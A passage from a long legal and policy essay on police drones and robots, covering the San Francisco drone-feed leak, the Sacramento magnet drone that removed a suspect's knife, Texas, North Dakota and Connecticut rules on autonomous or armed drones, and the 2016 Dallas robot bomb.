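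Courts allow officers to pat someone down for weapons during a stop because the officer might otherwise get hurt. That justification can be weaker when police use a robot, since its operator is at a safe distance. The project would therefore forbid police to use robots to touch people in search of weapons or contraband, unless this is necessary to prevent an imminent risk of death or injury. Police with a search warrant would have to record specific reasons for using a robot before sending it in.

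All of these rules apply equally to a drone on autopilot and one steered by hand. That is probably right for privacy, since a resident loses about as much of it either way.

### What leaked from San Francisco

The San Francisco leak gives an unusually direct view of what happens to bystanders when human pilots control the camera. In December 2025, someone with access to the police department's Skydio software created a link to the live feeds of five drones. The link had no password and lasted a year. Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, writes in *No data breach but plenty we can do better* that such links usually expire after 24 hours and concedes that his product made it much too easy to create an unprotected one.

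Two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found the link in a public archive of web addresses. They saved about 48 hours of material from mid-June 2026, which covered 20 flights and included more than three hours of colour video. The flight logs included the names of six police pilots.

Under the department's policy, pilots were already supposed to keep the camera on areas necessary to the mission and to take reasonable precautions, such as turning it away, where people expect privacy. The feeds instead showed complete missions from takeoff to landing (DroneXL, 2026). WIRED found that dozens of people's faces were clearly visible. In one video, a drone sent to look for a prowler zoomed in on a young person sitting on a roof with headphones on, then flew away. Stanley, who watched all the footage and wrote about it for the ACLU, could see people, furniture and a Persian carpet through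 apartment windows.

In the video that Stanley remembered best, a drone followed two men as they drove around, and zoomed in through the sunroof on the passenger's lap and phone. Stanley began to find their movements suspicious. Then the driver parked, opened the trunk and took out a basketball. No software had flagged the men to Stanley. Knowing that police were watching them was enough to make him suspicious, which suggests that a human observer can produce false alarms without software.

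The police replied that they follow a "strict policy" and use drones only for active criminal investigations, vehicle pursuits and training. They also said the researchers had obtained the link improperly, though Curry and Robert say they bypassed no security.

This is a small sample, from five drones in a fleet of 98, and some of the flights were for training. Stanley also accepts that a flight can save an officer a trip even if it finds nothing. But nobody chose these videos to make the programme look good or bad, so they are probably more typical than the clips that departments release. They are strong evidence that a human pilot and a written instruction to be careful don't by themselves keep bystanders out of the recording.

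Software might protect bystanders' privacy better than a pilot, because it could stop recording between the dock and the scene, or blur windows, on every flight without anyone having to remember. Stanley thinks that pointing the camera forwards on the way, as some departments do, would not be enough, because these cameras incidentally caught so many windows and rooftops.

San Francisco's rules may soon give pilots more freedom. The *Department Drone Policy Unit Order* of 2024 defined an operator as a sworn officer. The San Francisco Police Department's draft order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), states only that operators "should" be sworn officers. The draft would allow drones in any situation where the department could deploy an officer, except for a list of prohibited uses that includes force. Operators could close a call without anyone going to the scene, and the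 department could keep footage for up to 30 days even if it had no value as evidence.

The city's public defender, the ACLU of Northern California and 13 other groups asked the Police Commission to reject the draft. Their main objection, quoted in 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026), is that police could launch first, observe people "who are not suspected of anything", and then decide from the video whether to investigate them. The commission postponed the decision and told the department to respond to the groups.

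### The case for an early look, and for limits on it

Police argue that a drone's camera protects the people below it. In Axios' *CMPD will use drones as first responders* (2025), Johnny Jennings, then the police chief in Charlotte, North Carolina, says that if a drone shows a man is holding a cell phone, officers will respond differently, or may not need to respond at all. Bry similarly argues that live links let officers see what they are heading into and let commanders redirect an operation that is going wrong.

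This seems to be the strongest argument for police drones. An officer who knows the object is a phone is less likely to shoot its owner, and one who knows children are behind the suspect can choose a different approach.

The argument from crime figures is weaker. A San Francisco officer told KTVU that drones had played a huge part in reducing crime, which fell 25% in 2025 and a further 20% in 2026 up to that point. But the city introduced plate readers and other cameras over the same period, and crime also fell in many other American cities, so the figures can't show how much the drones contributed.

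Civil liberties groups object to the scale of drone surveillance, whether a person or software is flying. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* cites a WIRED analysis of Chula Vista, which estimated that an average flight potentially exposes about 4,700 residents to the camera. Blocks in the largely immigrant west of the city had drones overhead for ten times as long as blocks in the east. The ACLU of Northern California (2024) warns that drone programmes easily spread beyond their first uses, and says police in the region have already flown drones over student protests and homeless encampments.

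Stanley adds that nobody in the San Francisco videos ever looks up. People can hear a helicopter but don't notice these drones, and Stanley expects they will eventually behave as though police were always watching.

The two sides disagree less about the first minute of live video at an emergency than about what else police record and what they do with the footage. In Jennings's example, police need a live picture of one man's hand, but they don't need to record the trip there, store the video for a month or search it for faces. In slides for a federal workshop on drones, Stanley proposed banning AI analysis of the video and allowing only brief retention, with exceptions for evidence and for footage of police using force.

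The exception for force is hard to apply if the camera stays off until it is needed. A pilot may not know that officers are about to use force until they do, and a recording that starts then would miss the warnings and the approach that a court would want to see after *Barnes*. Recording everything at the scene and quickly deleting what nobody needs would preserve that evidence, but it would also mean filming some bystanders.

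## Taking a knife or a mask from a person: the Sacramento case

On June 18, 2026, a sheriff's deputy in Sacramento County, California, used a drone to take a knife from a man's hand. The drone was unarmed and the deputy steered it manually, so the case is a fairly clean test of what manual control contributes when a drone touches someone.

### The standoff on Goya Parkway

Police in nearby Folsom wanted the man, a 30-year-old parolee with a violent record. According to Radio Big Boy's *Deputies Use Drone With A Magnet To Disarm Suspect Hiding In Garage* (2026), he ran into a house when deputies tried to arrest him and hid in the garage. Someone had seen him with a gun earlier that day. A SWAT team surrounded the house and evacuated the neighbours. Negotiators tried to talk to him but got no answer.

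Deputies then searched the house with a small drone and found him lying in a corner of the garage. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* reports that one hand was under his body and the other held a knife. He was breathing but didn't respond. Tom Lee, the drone's pilot, said "going in there with a deputy seemed too dangerous".

A member of the SWAT team then thought of using a magnet, according to Radio Big Boy, while the other report credits the pilot. Deputies taped a vehicle recovery magnet to the bottom of a drone, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect*. DroneXL identifies the drone as a DJI Avata 2, a $999 consumer model that weighs about 377 grams and has propeller guards that let it bump into walls.

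Lee wore goggles that showed the drone's camera view and flew the drone back into the garage until the magnet caught the knife. The drone had to pull several times before the knife came free, according to a description of the video in Slashdot's *California Sheriff Says Their Drone Disarmed a Suspect, Shares Video on Instagram*. The drone then carried the knife back to the deputies.

The man eventually woke up, and deputies kept trying to talk him out. A robot dog named Buster cleared debris from the garage, and a police dog named Bo went in and bit the man. Deputies arrested him, and he received treatment for the bite. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet* concludes that the incident ended "without the use of force", but a police dog's bite is a use of force.

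### Whether the drone disarmed him

The sheriff's office called the operation a "nationwide first" and released a video of it set to the *Mission: Impossible* theme. It may be a first for drones, but deputies in Los Angeles County used a ground robot to take a man's rifle in 2016. In CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*, deputies say the Sacramento suspect appeared to be playing dead or lying in wait, either of which would mean he was awake. Sergeant Edward Igoe later said the man "did reanimate after his copious use of drugs", which suggests he had passed out.

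Sceptics focused on this point, which Ars Technica put in its headline, *Police tout using drone to disarm incapacitated person in “nationwide first”* (2026). One Slashdot commenter thought that deputies could have stood behind shields and used a magnet on a fishing pole. In *Robot Police Officers* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the operation a small step towards robot police, but some of his readers replied that the slightest resistance would have defeated the drone.

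A rough calculation suggests that those readers were right.

*Illustration 4.* Suppose the drone's motors can lift twice its own weight, or 754 grams, and the magnet weighs 100 grams. (Both figures are assumptions.) The drone and magnet together weigh 477 grams, so the lift left over for pulling on the knife is:

- 754 − 477 = 277 grams

That is less than the weight of a full can of soda. A sudden jerk would pull harder for an instant, but an awake adult gripping the handle would easily keep hold of it.

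The drone could therefore take the knife only from someone who wasn't really holding on to it, and "disarm" suggests more of a struggle than there was. The operation may still have been worthwhile. If the man had woken with the knife in his hand and a deputy standing over him, the deputy might well have shot him. Instead, the knife was gone by the time he woke. A fishing pole might also have worked, but someone would have had to get close enough to use it.

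The possible gun is a bigger problem for the sheriff's account, because taking the knife still left any gun that was under the man's body. That may be why a robot and a dog went in ahead of the deputies.

Removing the knife also affects how a court would judge the bite under the reasonable-force test. A man is usually less of a threat without a knife, so disarming him weakens the case for any force that follows. The possible gun still counted in the deputies' favour. But what the man was doing when the dog reached him also matters, and Hoodline's *Sacramento Cops Fly 'Magnet Drone' Into Standoff to Snatch Suspect's Knife* (2026) notes that the sheriff's office gave no full timeline.

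### What the pilot had to judge

Unlike a pepper-spray nozzle, a magnet has no trigger. An ordinary one attracts any steel that comes close enough, so the decisive act was steering it the last few inches. A rule that a human must "trigger the equipment" would make little sense for this drone. The rule would have to require a person to fly the final approach, or at least to approve it. An ordinary magnet also can't release on command, so if the man had tightened his grip, the drone might have been stuck to a knife he was holding.

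Lee's hardest judgement was whether the man was conscious. The deputies could see that he was breathing, and software could plausibly detect his chest moving. But a person pretending to be unconscious also breathes. The deputies couldn't tell which he was doing, and in effect found out by pulling on the knife. NBC Palm Springs reports that they ruled out an ambush only once the knife was out of the building.

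Having a human at the controls didn't resolve the uncertainty, but it meant the people deciding knew how uncertain they were and could choose a step that put no deputy within reach of the knife. Software could do this too if it reported its uncertainty accurately and referred the decision to a person when the man's condition was unclear. A system that had to label him "conscious" or "unconscious" would be much more dangerous.

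Lee also had to consider how the man might react. CBS News' *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone* describes another standoff in the county, in which the suspect was awake and shot down a drone. Losing a cheap drone does little harm, but a startled man might cut himself, or grab a gun if he had one. Software could probably help by tracking his hand and backing the drone away at the first twitch, faster than a pilot could. If it retreated unnecessarily, the pilot could try again, so it seems reasonable to let software abort the approach by itself, much as it could block the use of force when a bystander appears.

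The man might also have had a second weapon within reach, and no camera could see under his body. The deputies suspected a gun because of what someone had seen earlier in the day. Software that analysed only the video might have found one knife and no gun, but a pilot in contact with the team would know that this did not rule out a gun. A department could also give the software the earlier sighting, but someone would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable and be accountable for that decision.

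The flying may be the easiest part to automate. Bringing a magnet up to a visible piece of metal is a well-defined task, and a drone that could do it reliably might be steadier than a human pilot. A person could approve the approach, then watch with a stop button at hand, which would put a human in the loop for starting the approach and on the loop for the rest. Today's police fleets may not be capable of this. DroneXL argues that the expensive autonomous drones police buy can't handle tight indoor spaces, and gives Lee's skill much of the credit.

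A quick handover would have mattered very little here. The man lay still, deputies had surrounded the house, and the drone could fly for about 23 minutes on one battery. If software had flown it to the garage door, Lee could have taken over at that point and spent several minutes studying the scene. Lee also had only one aircraft to fly and a team to consult. These conditions are close to ideal for manual control, so the operation is weak evidence of how well a pilot would do against someone who was awake and moving.

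### Removing a mask

There appears to be no public record of a police drone removing a mask or other face covering. No company seems to sell a drone for this purpose, and no published police policy seems to mention it. But a drone with a small hook or gripper could probably pull a loose mask off someone who lay as still as the man in the garage.

The case for taking a mask from a person is much weaker than the case for taking a knife, because a mask doesn't threaten anyone. A gunman might wear a respirator to withstand tear gas, but even then the danger comes from the gun. The best reason for removing a mask would be medical, for instance if an unconscious person couldn't breathe properly and nobody could safely reach them.

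Removing a mask also requires the drone to get closer to the person. The man in Sacramento held the knife with his arm outstretched, but removing a mask would bring spinning propellers within inches of a person's eyes. The wearer may have tied or pinned the mask in place, and a drone that pulled on it could hurt their neck or ears.

Police would usually want the mask off to identify the wearer, and a court would probably call removing it a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an officer who moved stereo equipment slightly to read its serial numbers had searched it. Lifting a mask to see the face underneath looks similar, and it also involves a person's body. The Court did say in *United States v. Dionisio* (1973) that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be "a mystery to the world". But that case was about voice recordings, and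 the remark concerned features that people normally show in public, whereas someone wearing a mask has covered their face. Neither case involved a mask or a drone.

Police also have gentler ways to identify people. In many states, an officer who lawfully stops a suspect can require them to give their name. Some places restrict masks in public, usually with exceptions for health and religion, and an officer there can order someone to take a mask off. The wearer then has a chance to explain or to remove it themselves.

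Putting the mask back on wouldn't undo the harm, because the drone would have recorded the person's face. EFF's *Drones and robots* points out that police can later run such footage through face recognition. Washington's ban on facial recognition by police drones would prevent that step but not the removal of the mask. The Policing Project's proposed limit on using robots to search people for weapons and contraband wouldn't clearly cover removing a mask either, though its point about operators at a safe distance does apply.

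People cover their faces for many legitimate reasons. Someone having chemotherapy may need a respirator in a crowd, a Muslim woman may wear a niqab so that men outside her family don't see or film her face, and a protester may worry about being recognised by an employer or a foreign government. A plain black mask could belong to a patient, a protester or a robber, and neither a pilot nor software can reliably tell which from video. An officer on the scene can ask, and can arrange for a woman to check a niqab wearer's identity in private. A drone can ask through a speaker, but it can't provide that privacy.

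Manual control therefore helps much less with a mask than with a knife. In the garage, a pilot could respond second by second to what the man did. With a mask, the main question is whether police should uncover the person's face at all, and that doesn't depend on how carefully the pilot flies. A ban on removing masks by drone, with an exception for medical emergencies, seems better than requiring a pilot to take over first.

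### Whether a magnet makes a drone "armed"

Rules about weapons, including the federal ban, would probably miss both of these uses. (For a few seconds the Sacramento drone did carry a dangerous weapon, namely the knife, but it would be odd to call the drone "armed" with it.)

Two California bills would have defined "weapon". Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024) analyses a bill that defined a weapon as a device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation, or physical injury". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), which failed in February 2026, had a narrower definition and exempted government employees acting within the scope of their jobs. Both definitions depend on what a device is designed to do. A recovery magnet is designed to pick up metal, so it falls outside them. A gripper probably does too, even if police use it to tear off a scarf and injure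 the wearer.

EFF instead wants policies that stop drones and robots from inflicting any bodily harm, including with less-lethal weapons. Under that rule, a drone could take a knife from someone's hand only if the blade didn't cut them. This is closer to what matters, but the pilot may not know in advance whether the person will be cut. The rule would also let a drone take a phone from somebody filming the police, as long as it didn't hurt them. A rule on contact would avoid this problem. It could cover any deliberate contact with a person, or with something they are holding or wearing, and then permit specific actions such as removing a weapon.

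AB 481, California's law on police "military equipment", covers more than weapons. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains that local police and sheriffs need their elected governing body to approve a policy for such equipment, whether or not it came from the military. The law's list includes all remotely piloted drones, with "weaponized" aircraft as a separate category. Legislators amended the definition in 2024, but the Salinas Police Department's *AB 481 Categories List 2025* (2026) still includes both categories. The Sacramento drone was therefore subject to AB 481 even without the magnet taped to it.

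Some sheriffs object to having their drones classed as military equipment. In its post about the operation, Sacramento complained that its drones count as such "even though anyone can purchase them at their local Walmart". *Sheriff Defends Use of Police Equipment* (Meeker, 2026) reports that Sheriff Kory Honea of Butte County made the same complaint in March 2026. Their objection to the name is reasonable, but California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2014* (2024) would also have changed which drones the rules cover, by limiting the drone category to "weaponized" drones. The bill stalled after its author cancelled the first hearing. If it had passed, a sheriff could have argued that a drone with a magnet needed no approval.

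Under AB 481, an agency needs approval before it uses equipment "for a purpose, in a manner, or by a person not previously approved". Sacramento probably did not have approval for the magnet. The Sacramento County Sheriff's Office's *Annual Military Equipment Use Report for 2025* lists four Avata 2 drones, described as small indoor aircraft with cameras. It justifies the drone fleet mainly by what drones let commanders see, and mentions carrying a payload only for a larger model used in search and rescue. The section on ground robots, however, says that they can "manipulate, or move items".

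This reads as though the county had approved robots to handle objects and drones to observe. The sheriff could reply that the report also lists safety and fewer uses of force as reasons to have drones, and that the magnet served both. That is a good argument about the drone's purpose, but it is harder to argue that pulling a knife from someone's hand was an approved *manner* of using it. No court appears to have ruled on the question. DroneXL asked whether one pilot had improvised the use of the magnet or was following a policy, and reported that the sheriff's office had not addressed this.

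The supervisors might well have agreed if the office had asked. Abridged's *Sacramento County approves $1 million in new military equipment* reports that they voted 4–0 for purchases that included a $449,000 robot dog, and allowed 27 more drones. But a board can't hold a public hearing while a man lies in a garage with a knife, and the guidance lists no emergency exception to the rule on new uses. The practical solution is for the board to approve a policy on attachments beforehand. The policy could specify what a drone may take from a person, who may authorise this and whether the pilot must steer the final approach. AB 481 requires a policy to state the authorised uses and training for each type of equipment, but leaves the choice between manual and automatic control to the county.

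## The Texas law against deadly force by autonomous drones

Texas, unlike California, has a statewide rule on automatic control. In 2021 its legislators banned deadly force by an "autonomous drone" but still allowed it by a drone with a human pilot. They didn't stop software from using lesser force. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on what counts as autonomous, which the law defines in one line.

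### What section 9.54 requires

The rule comes from the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1758* and is now section 9.54 of the state's Penal Code. Chapter 9 of the code sets out when someone who used force has a defence to a criminal charge, and its Subchapter E covers law enforcement. An officer who uses force by drone can rely on Subchapter E only if four conditions hold:

- The person using force worked for a law enforcement agency at the time.
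- Another provision of Subchapter E would have justified the force. If an officer couldn't lawfully shoot someone with a pistol, a drone doesn't change that.
- The force was not deadly force by means of an autonomous drone.
- The agency had already adopted a policy on force by drone and submitted it to the Texas Commission on Law Enforcement, and the officer followed it.

The Texas Penal Code's *Limitation on Use of Force by Drone* (2025) defines an autonomous drone as "a drone that operates autonomously through computer software or other programming". The definition is circular, and it doesn't mention following, aiming or firing. Legislators have amended the section only once since 2021, to update its cross-references.

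The Texas Code of Criminal Procedure's *Law Enforcement Policy on Use of Force by Drone* (2023) defines "drone" to include boats, ground vehicles and other robots, whether a human operator or software controls them. The robot that killed the Dallas gunman in 2016 would count as a drone, but the autonomy condition wouldn't have prevented its use because officers controlled it remotely.

The Texas House Homeland Security & Public Safety Committee's *Bill Analysis* notes that Section 9.54 removes a defence but doesn't create a crime. An officer who broke the rule would face the ordinary law on assault or homicide without the usual police defence. That is a serious deterrent, but it applies only after somebody has been hurt. A department could buy and fly a drone that can fire by itself without breaching the section.

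The rule may also have a gap. Section 9.54 limits only what is justified "under this subchapter", and self-defence and defence of another person are in a different subchapter. An officer who sent an autonomous armed drone to stop a gunman might try to rely on those defences instead. But the section begins "Notwithstanding any other law", which could persuade a court to reject the argument.

Every agency that uses or plans to use a drone for police work must file a policy, even if the drone carries only a camera. *Amarillo Independent School District Police Department*, an entry in the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, records that the school district's police force filed a policy. Agencies must submit their policies by January 1 of each even-numbered year. But the law sets no minimum content, so a policy on force can be very short.

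### How a near-total ban became a rule about autonomy

The original bill was much stricter. It would have banned deadly force by any unmanned aircraft, no matter who or what was flying it, and required the governor's specific approval for each use of lesser force. Flying an aircraft equipped with certain weapons would also have been a misdemeanour.

A House committee replaced all of this with the four conditions. The original applied only to aircraft. The new version covered other machines too, but it required far less of the people using them. The original would have barred pilots from killing anyone with a drone, and they would have had to call the governor even to use pepper spray. The replacement let a pilot use deadly force without any approval beyond what the department's policy required.

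The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021) explains that the bill "recognizes the necessary human element of policing" and bars deadly force by a "fully autonomous drone". The law does not include the word "fully". This could matter a great deal for a drone that shares the work with a person, because it might be autonomous but not fully autonomous.

Two years later, Senator Brian Birdwell, who had sponsored the bill in the Senate, tried to add a stricter approval rule. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1899* (2023) would have required the head of the agency to approve each use of deadly force by drone beforehand, and the officer to reasonably believe that such force was necessary to protect someone from an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Neither requirement appears in the 2025 code. The proposal would not have clarified what "autonomous" means.

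### Grand Prairie's version

Grand Prairie, Texas, revised its drone policy ten days before the first filing deadline. The Grand Prairie Police Department's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (SUAS)* (2018) deals with force in two sentences. The first permits force by drone if the force meets "any of the justification provisions" in Subchapter E. The second prohibits deadly force by an autonomous drone that functions through software "without a human operator".

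The first sentence is looser than state law. An officer in Texas needs an ordinary justification and must also meet the other conditions of section 9.54, but the word "any" suggests that a justification alone is enough. State law still applies, so the difference probably wouldn't help an officer in court, but someone who reads only the policy could misunderstand the rule.

The second sentence is more specific than the statute because it identifies what an autonomous drone lacks, but it doesn't specify what the operator has to do. Elsewhere, the policy describes the pilot in charge as having "total control and authority over the flight operations", even though the drone can launch and return home by itself. If someone can be in total control while software flies the drone, the department could plausibly call a person with a stop button an "operator" too.

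The clause bans only deadly force by drones that no human controls. The Dallas Express describes it too broadly, as a ban on force by such drones. The same report notes that Dallas prohibits armed drones unless the police chief authorises them.

### Four test cases

The following four hypothetical cases test how the statute applies. In each, the agency has filed its policy, and an officer standing nearby could lawfully have used the same force. The drone carries a gun in every case except the third.

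"Operates autonomously" makes more sense as a description of how the drone uses force than of the drone as a whole. If it described the whole drone, a drone that hovers on autopilot would be autonomous even when a pilot fires the gun. Software keeps nearly every modern drone steady, so this reading would bar almost all deadly force by drone. Legislators had just removed a ban like that from the bill, and they are unlikely to have put it back through a definition.

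In the first case, the pilot picks out a man who is shooting at people. Software keeps the gun pointed at him, and the pilot presses the button to fire.

This is probably lawful, since a human is in the loop for firing. But it isn't certain, because the text doesn't exclude aiming from the meaning of "operates". It would be even less certain if the software had also picked out the man and the pilot had only confirmed its choice. Grand Prairie's clause permits both versions because the drone has an operator.

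In Case 2, the software identifies a gunman, aims and starts a three-second countdown. A supervisor is watching and could press "stop" but doesn't do so in time, and the software fires.

The statute clearly covers this case, because the drone chose the target and fired through software, and the law has no exception for supervision. A department could make only a weak argument from the Senate analysis that a supervised drone isn't "fully" autonomous. The word "fully" isn't in the law, and even Sinclair's scheme counts a drone that acts under supervision as fully autonomous. Grand Prairie's clause, however, may not apply if the supervisor is an operator, which would make the city's policy narrower than the state law it is meant to carry out.

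*Case 3: software fires pepper spray.* The software decides that a man is about to attack someone and sprays him. Nobody approves it.

The autonomy condition concerns only deadly force, so it doesn't apply to ordinary use of pepper spray. But under the Texas Penal Code's *Justification Excluding Criminal Responsibility*, force is deadly if "in the manner of its use" it can cause death or serious bodily injury. Spraying a man at the edge of a roof could meet that definition.

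The software's decision could still fail the second condition. Texas's main provision on police force covers force that an officer reasonably believes is immediately necessary to make an arrest or prevent an escape. If software sprayed the man on its own, perhaps no officer held that belief. The officer who launched the drone could claim to have expected that force would be necessary, but that is much weaker than a claim to have watched the man raise his fist. So the ordinary justification may require a human decision where the autonomy rule doesn't, though the text doesn't settle the question.

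In Case 4, an officer marks a gunman on the screen and approves the shot. The software follows the gunman behind some parked cars, waits for a clear line of fire, and shoots 60 seconds after the approval.

The statute doesn't settle this case. A department could argue that the officer made the decision and the software merely carried it out, like a trigger with a delay. But the software determined when to fire, and by then the officer's decision was a minute old. If the approval had come an hour earlier, few people would accept that the officer had decided on that shot, yet Section 9.54 sets no limit on how old a human decision can be.

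The ordinary justification also helps a little here. An officer who kept watching and could cancel the shot might still reasonably have believed it was necessary when the gun fired, but this would be much harder to show for an officer who approved the target and then turned to another screen.

### North Dakota's line between lethal and less-lethal weapons

North Dakota lawmakers focused on the weapon instead of the software. In 2015 Representative Rick Becker introduced a bill that mainly required police to get warrants for drone surveillance, but also banned both lethal and nonlethal weapons on police drones. The marked-up draft of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328* shows an amendment that struck out "or nonlethal", along with a list of examples that included pepper spray, bean bag guns and sound-based weapons.

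*N.D. Allows Less-Lethal Weapons on L.E. UAVs* (2015) reports that Bruce Burkett of North Dakota's peace officers' association had urged the change. According to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2015 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2015), the chairman, Kim Koppelman, told members that the proposed amendments came from the law enforcement community. The majority leader wanted every bill out of committee that day, and Koppelman called the proposal a "place holder" that the Senate could still fix. The ban that became law covered only lethal weapons.

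The law didn't mention less-lethal weapons, though news reports such as New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015) concluded, as Sinclair did, that the state had explicitly allowed them. Koppelman had told a hearing that the state had no drone rules, so the law seems to have banned lethal weapons on police drones without changing the rules for less-lethal ones. Becker still lost most of the ban, having wanted a "nice, red line" against any weapon, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site.

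Becker tried again in 2017 with a bill for a wider ban. Prairie Public's *House rejects further limits on weaponizing drones* (2017) quotes his argument that a drone takes away an officer's ability "to look into the eyes" of the person targeted. Koppelman replied that a wider ban would restrict police too much. The House rejected the bill by 56 votes to 36. A 2019 bill to ban "lethal, less lethal, or nonlethal" weapons on drones didn't change the law either.

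At least one agency restricted weapons on its drones more than it had to. Popular Science's *No, North Dakota Isn’t Outfitting Police Drones With Tasers* reports that the Grand Forks County sheriff's policy ruled out projectiles, chemical agents and electrical weapons.

### North Dakota's 2025 rule on human control

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) changed the state's law in April 2025. Lethal weapons on police drones remain illegal, and a drone may use a less-lethal weapon only if the weapon is "controlled remotely and cannot be activated autonomously". The act defines "remotely" as "directly controlled by human action and decisions", and "autonomously" as without direct human control. Agencies must also adopt a policy naming who can authorise force.

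The rule began as a bill that would have stopped police from using drones or robots to conduct hostage negotiations, manage traffic or gather evidence without a warrant. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) and the testimony filed with them contain strong objections from police. Dustin Miller, a sergeant in Bismarck, said that getting a warrant in an emergency often takes two or three hours. When a later draft banned lethal weapons on all robots, Sheriff Jesse Jahner of Cass County warned that the bomb squad would lose the "disruptor cannon" on its robot and might have to handle explosives by hand.

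Jahner also complained that the draft's definition of "robot" was broad enough to include body cameras. TechND, a technology industry group, proposed a narrower definition based on whether a machine works without "real-time human control". The Senate committee adopted most of that wording and, in the same amendment, added the rule on activating weapons. According to the committee's minutes, groups that had opposed the bill agreed to the changes. The final votes were 91–0 and 46–0.

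An attempt to ban less-lethal weapons had failed in the same state eight years earlier, but nobody voted against requiring a person to control them. Police presumably gave up little, since they could keep every weapon they were already allowed to use and lost only an automatic mode they may never have wanted.

The North Dakota rule handles the four cases better than the Texas one. It bans the gun in Cases 1, 2 and 4 because a drone may not carry one. If the drone carried pepper spray instead, Cases 2 and 4 would still be illegal because software would activate the weapon. Case 3, which the Texas autonomy rule does not cover, would be illegal for the same reason. Only Case 1 would remain uncertain, because the pilot activates the spray but software aims it, so the weapon may not count as "directly controlled by human action and decisions."

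The word "cannot" also makes North Dakota's rule stricter than the Texas law, which covers how a drone used force and is applied after the event. North Dakota bars agencies from authorising a weapon that is *able* to activate autonomously. A drone with an automatic firing mode would arguably break that rule even if the pilot had switched the mode off, and someone could check for the mode before the drone flew.

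The act is less clear about ground robots. Police may use a robot armed with a lethal weapon to deal with explosives, or to prevent imminent death or serious injury where an officer could lawfully use lethal force, provided a person controls the weapon. But "robot" now means a machine that works at least partly without real-time human control. A bomb robot that an officer controls entirely in real time seems to fall outside that definition and therefore outside these limits. Jahner's bomb squad would probably welcome that, but the act may therefore not cover a killing like the one in Dallas.

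### Connecticut's exemption for police

Connecticut considered a restriction that depended on who was using the drone. According to the ACLU of Connecticut, the state's 2017 bill would originally have prevented police from arming drones. That March, the legislature's Judiciary Committee amended it to make arming a drone a crime for everyone except police in certain circumstances. The exemption included lethal weapons.

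Senator John Kissel, who co-chaired the committee, defended the exemption in remarks carried by SOFREP, a military news site. He had in mind "very limited circumstances", such as a gunman on a campus, or a kidnapping in which police wanted to blow out a tire. These examples need different rules because a pilot shooting at a tire can wait for a clear road, while one confronting a gunman may have only seconds to decide whether to kill.

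The bill died in another committee on May 1, 2017. The ACLU of Connecticut (2017) announced that members had voted to reject it, but Unmanned Aerial, a trade site, reported that they had failed to agree and taken no action. Representative Joe Verrengia, the committee's co-chair, called it "dead for now".

According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2017), the amended bill would have required the state's police training council to write a model policy covering armed drones, which every department would have had to match or exceed. That policy could have defined a human operator once for the whole state. Texas has no such model policy. Each department writes its own, and Grand Prairie's does not define "operator".

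## Permission from a commander: Dallas, San Francisco and New Orleans

The Texas law depends on whether a person or software used the deadly force. Some police policies instead allow a weapon on a robot or drone if a senior officer gives permission. These policies make it clear who approved the weapon, but they rarely mention software. Dallas police had both a commander's permission and full manual control when they killed a man with a robot in 2016, so their case is a good way to see which questions remain when police have both.

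### The Dallas robot bomb

On the night of July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot police officers at a protest march in downtown Dallas and then retreated into a community college. By about 10 p.m. a SWAT team had cornered him in an alcove on the second floor. In *Standoff*, Thompson (2020) tells what happened next largely from the viewpoint of Jeremy Borchardt, an officer who specialised in using explosives to get the team past barriers.

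Borchardt and the team went through several other options first:

- Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting. Many officers had also arrived without gas masks, and he might have brought one.
- The team's .50-calibre rifles could fire through the wall, but nobody knew exactly where he was. The building was full of police, and the team wasn't certain that all the students and teachers had left.
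- Explosives might have opened a hole for a sniper. When Borchardt tried to pry open a nearby door, Johnson heard him and shouted.
- One robot could hold a shotgun, but it moved slowly and Johnson might have disabled it before it fired.

Borchardt had been using another robot to place small charges on doors. He suggested driving it up to Johnson with a pound of explosives, a charge large enough not to need careful aiming.

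His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused. The team normally used grams of explosive, and the blast in a closed corridor could injure officers' ears, brains and internal organs. If they retreated far enough to be safe and the bomb failed, Johnson might escape and kill more people. Borchardt replied that they already had authority to use deadly force, and that the department's orders let them use any available weapon. He thought an officer sent down that hallway would die. Hertel then agreed, and told the team to start building the bomb and to ask an outside explosives expert about the size of the charge.

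The police chief, David Brown, then gave permission. "I approved it. And I will do it again," he said on CNN, as reported by The Washington Times (2016). NBC News' *Dallas Police Chief David Brown on Bombing Attack Suspect* reports that his only guidance to the robot's operators was not to "bring the building down". Brown also said that two officers used the explosive device, according to ABC7's *Dallas PD chief defends decision to kill suspect in deadly ambush*. People, not software, therefore chose the target and the moment.

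Brown, the chief, seems to have been less involved in the details than the officers under him. Borchardt and Hertel worried about the size of the charge, the safety of their colleagues and who else might be in the building, and Brown had to rely on their answers. That is normal for a chief in an emergency, but it makes the soundness of his permission depend on the quality of their advice.

The people who gave the advice had no plan to follow. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* reports that the department, when asked for all its training material on the robot, produced only a seven-slide presentation from 2003, which did not cover using the machine as a weapon. Brown said his officers had improvised the idea in 15 or 20 minutes.

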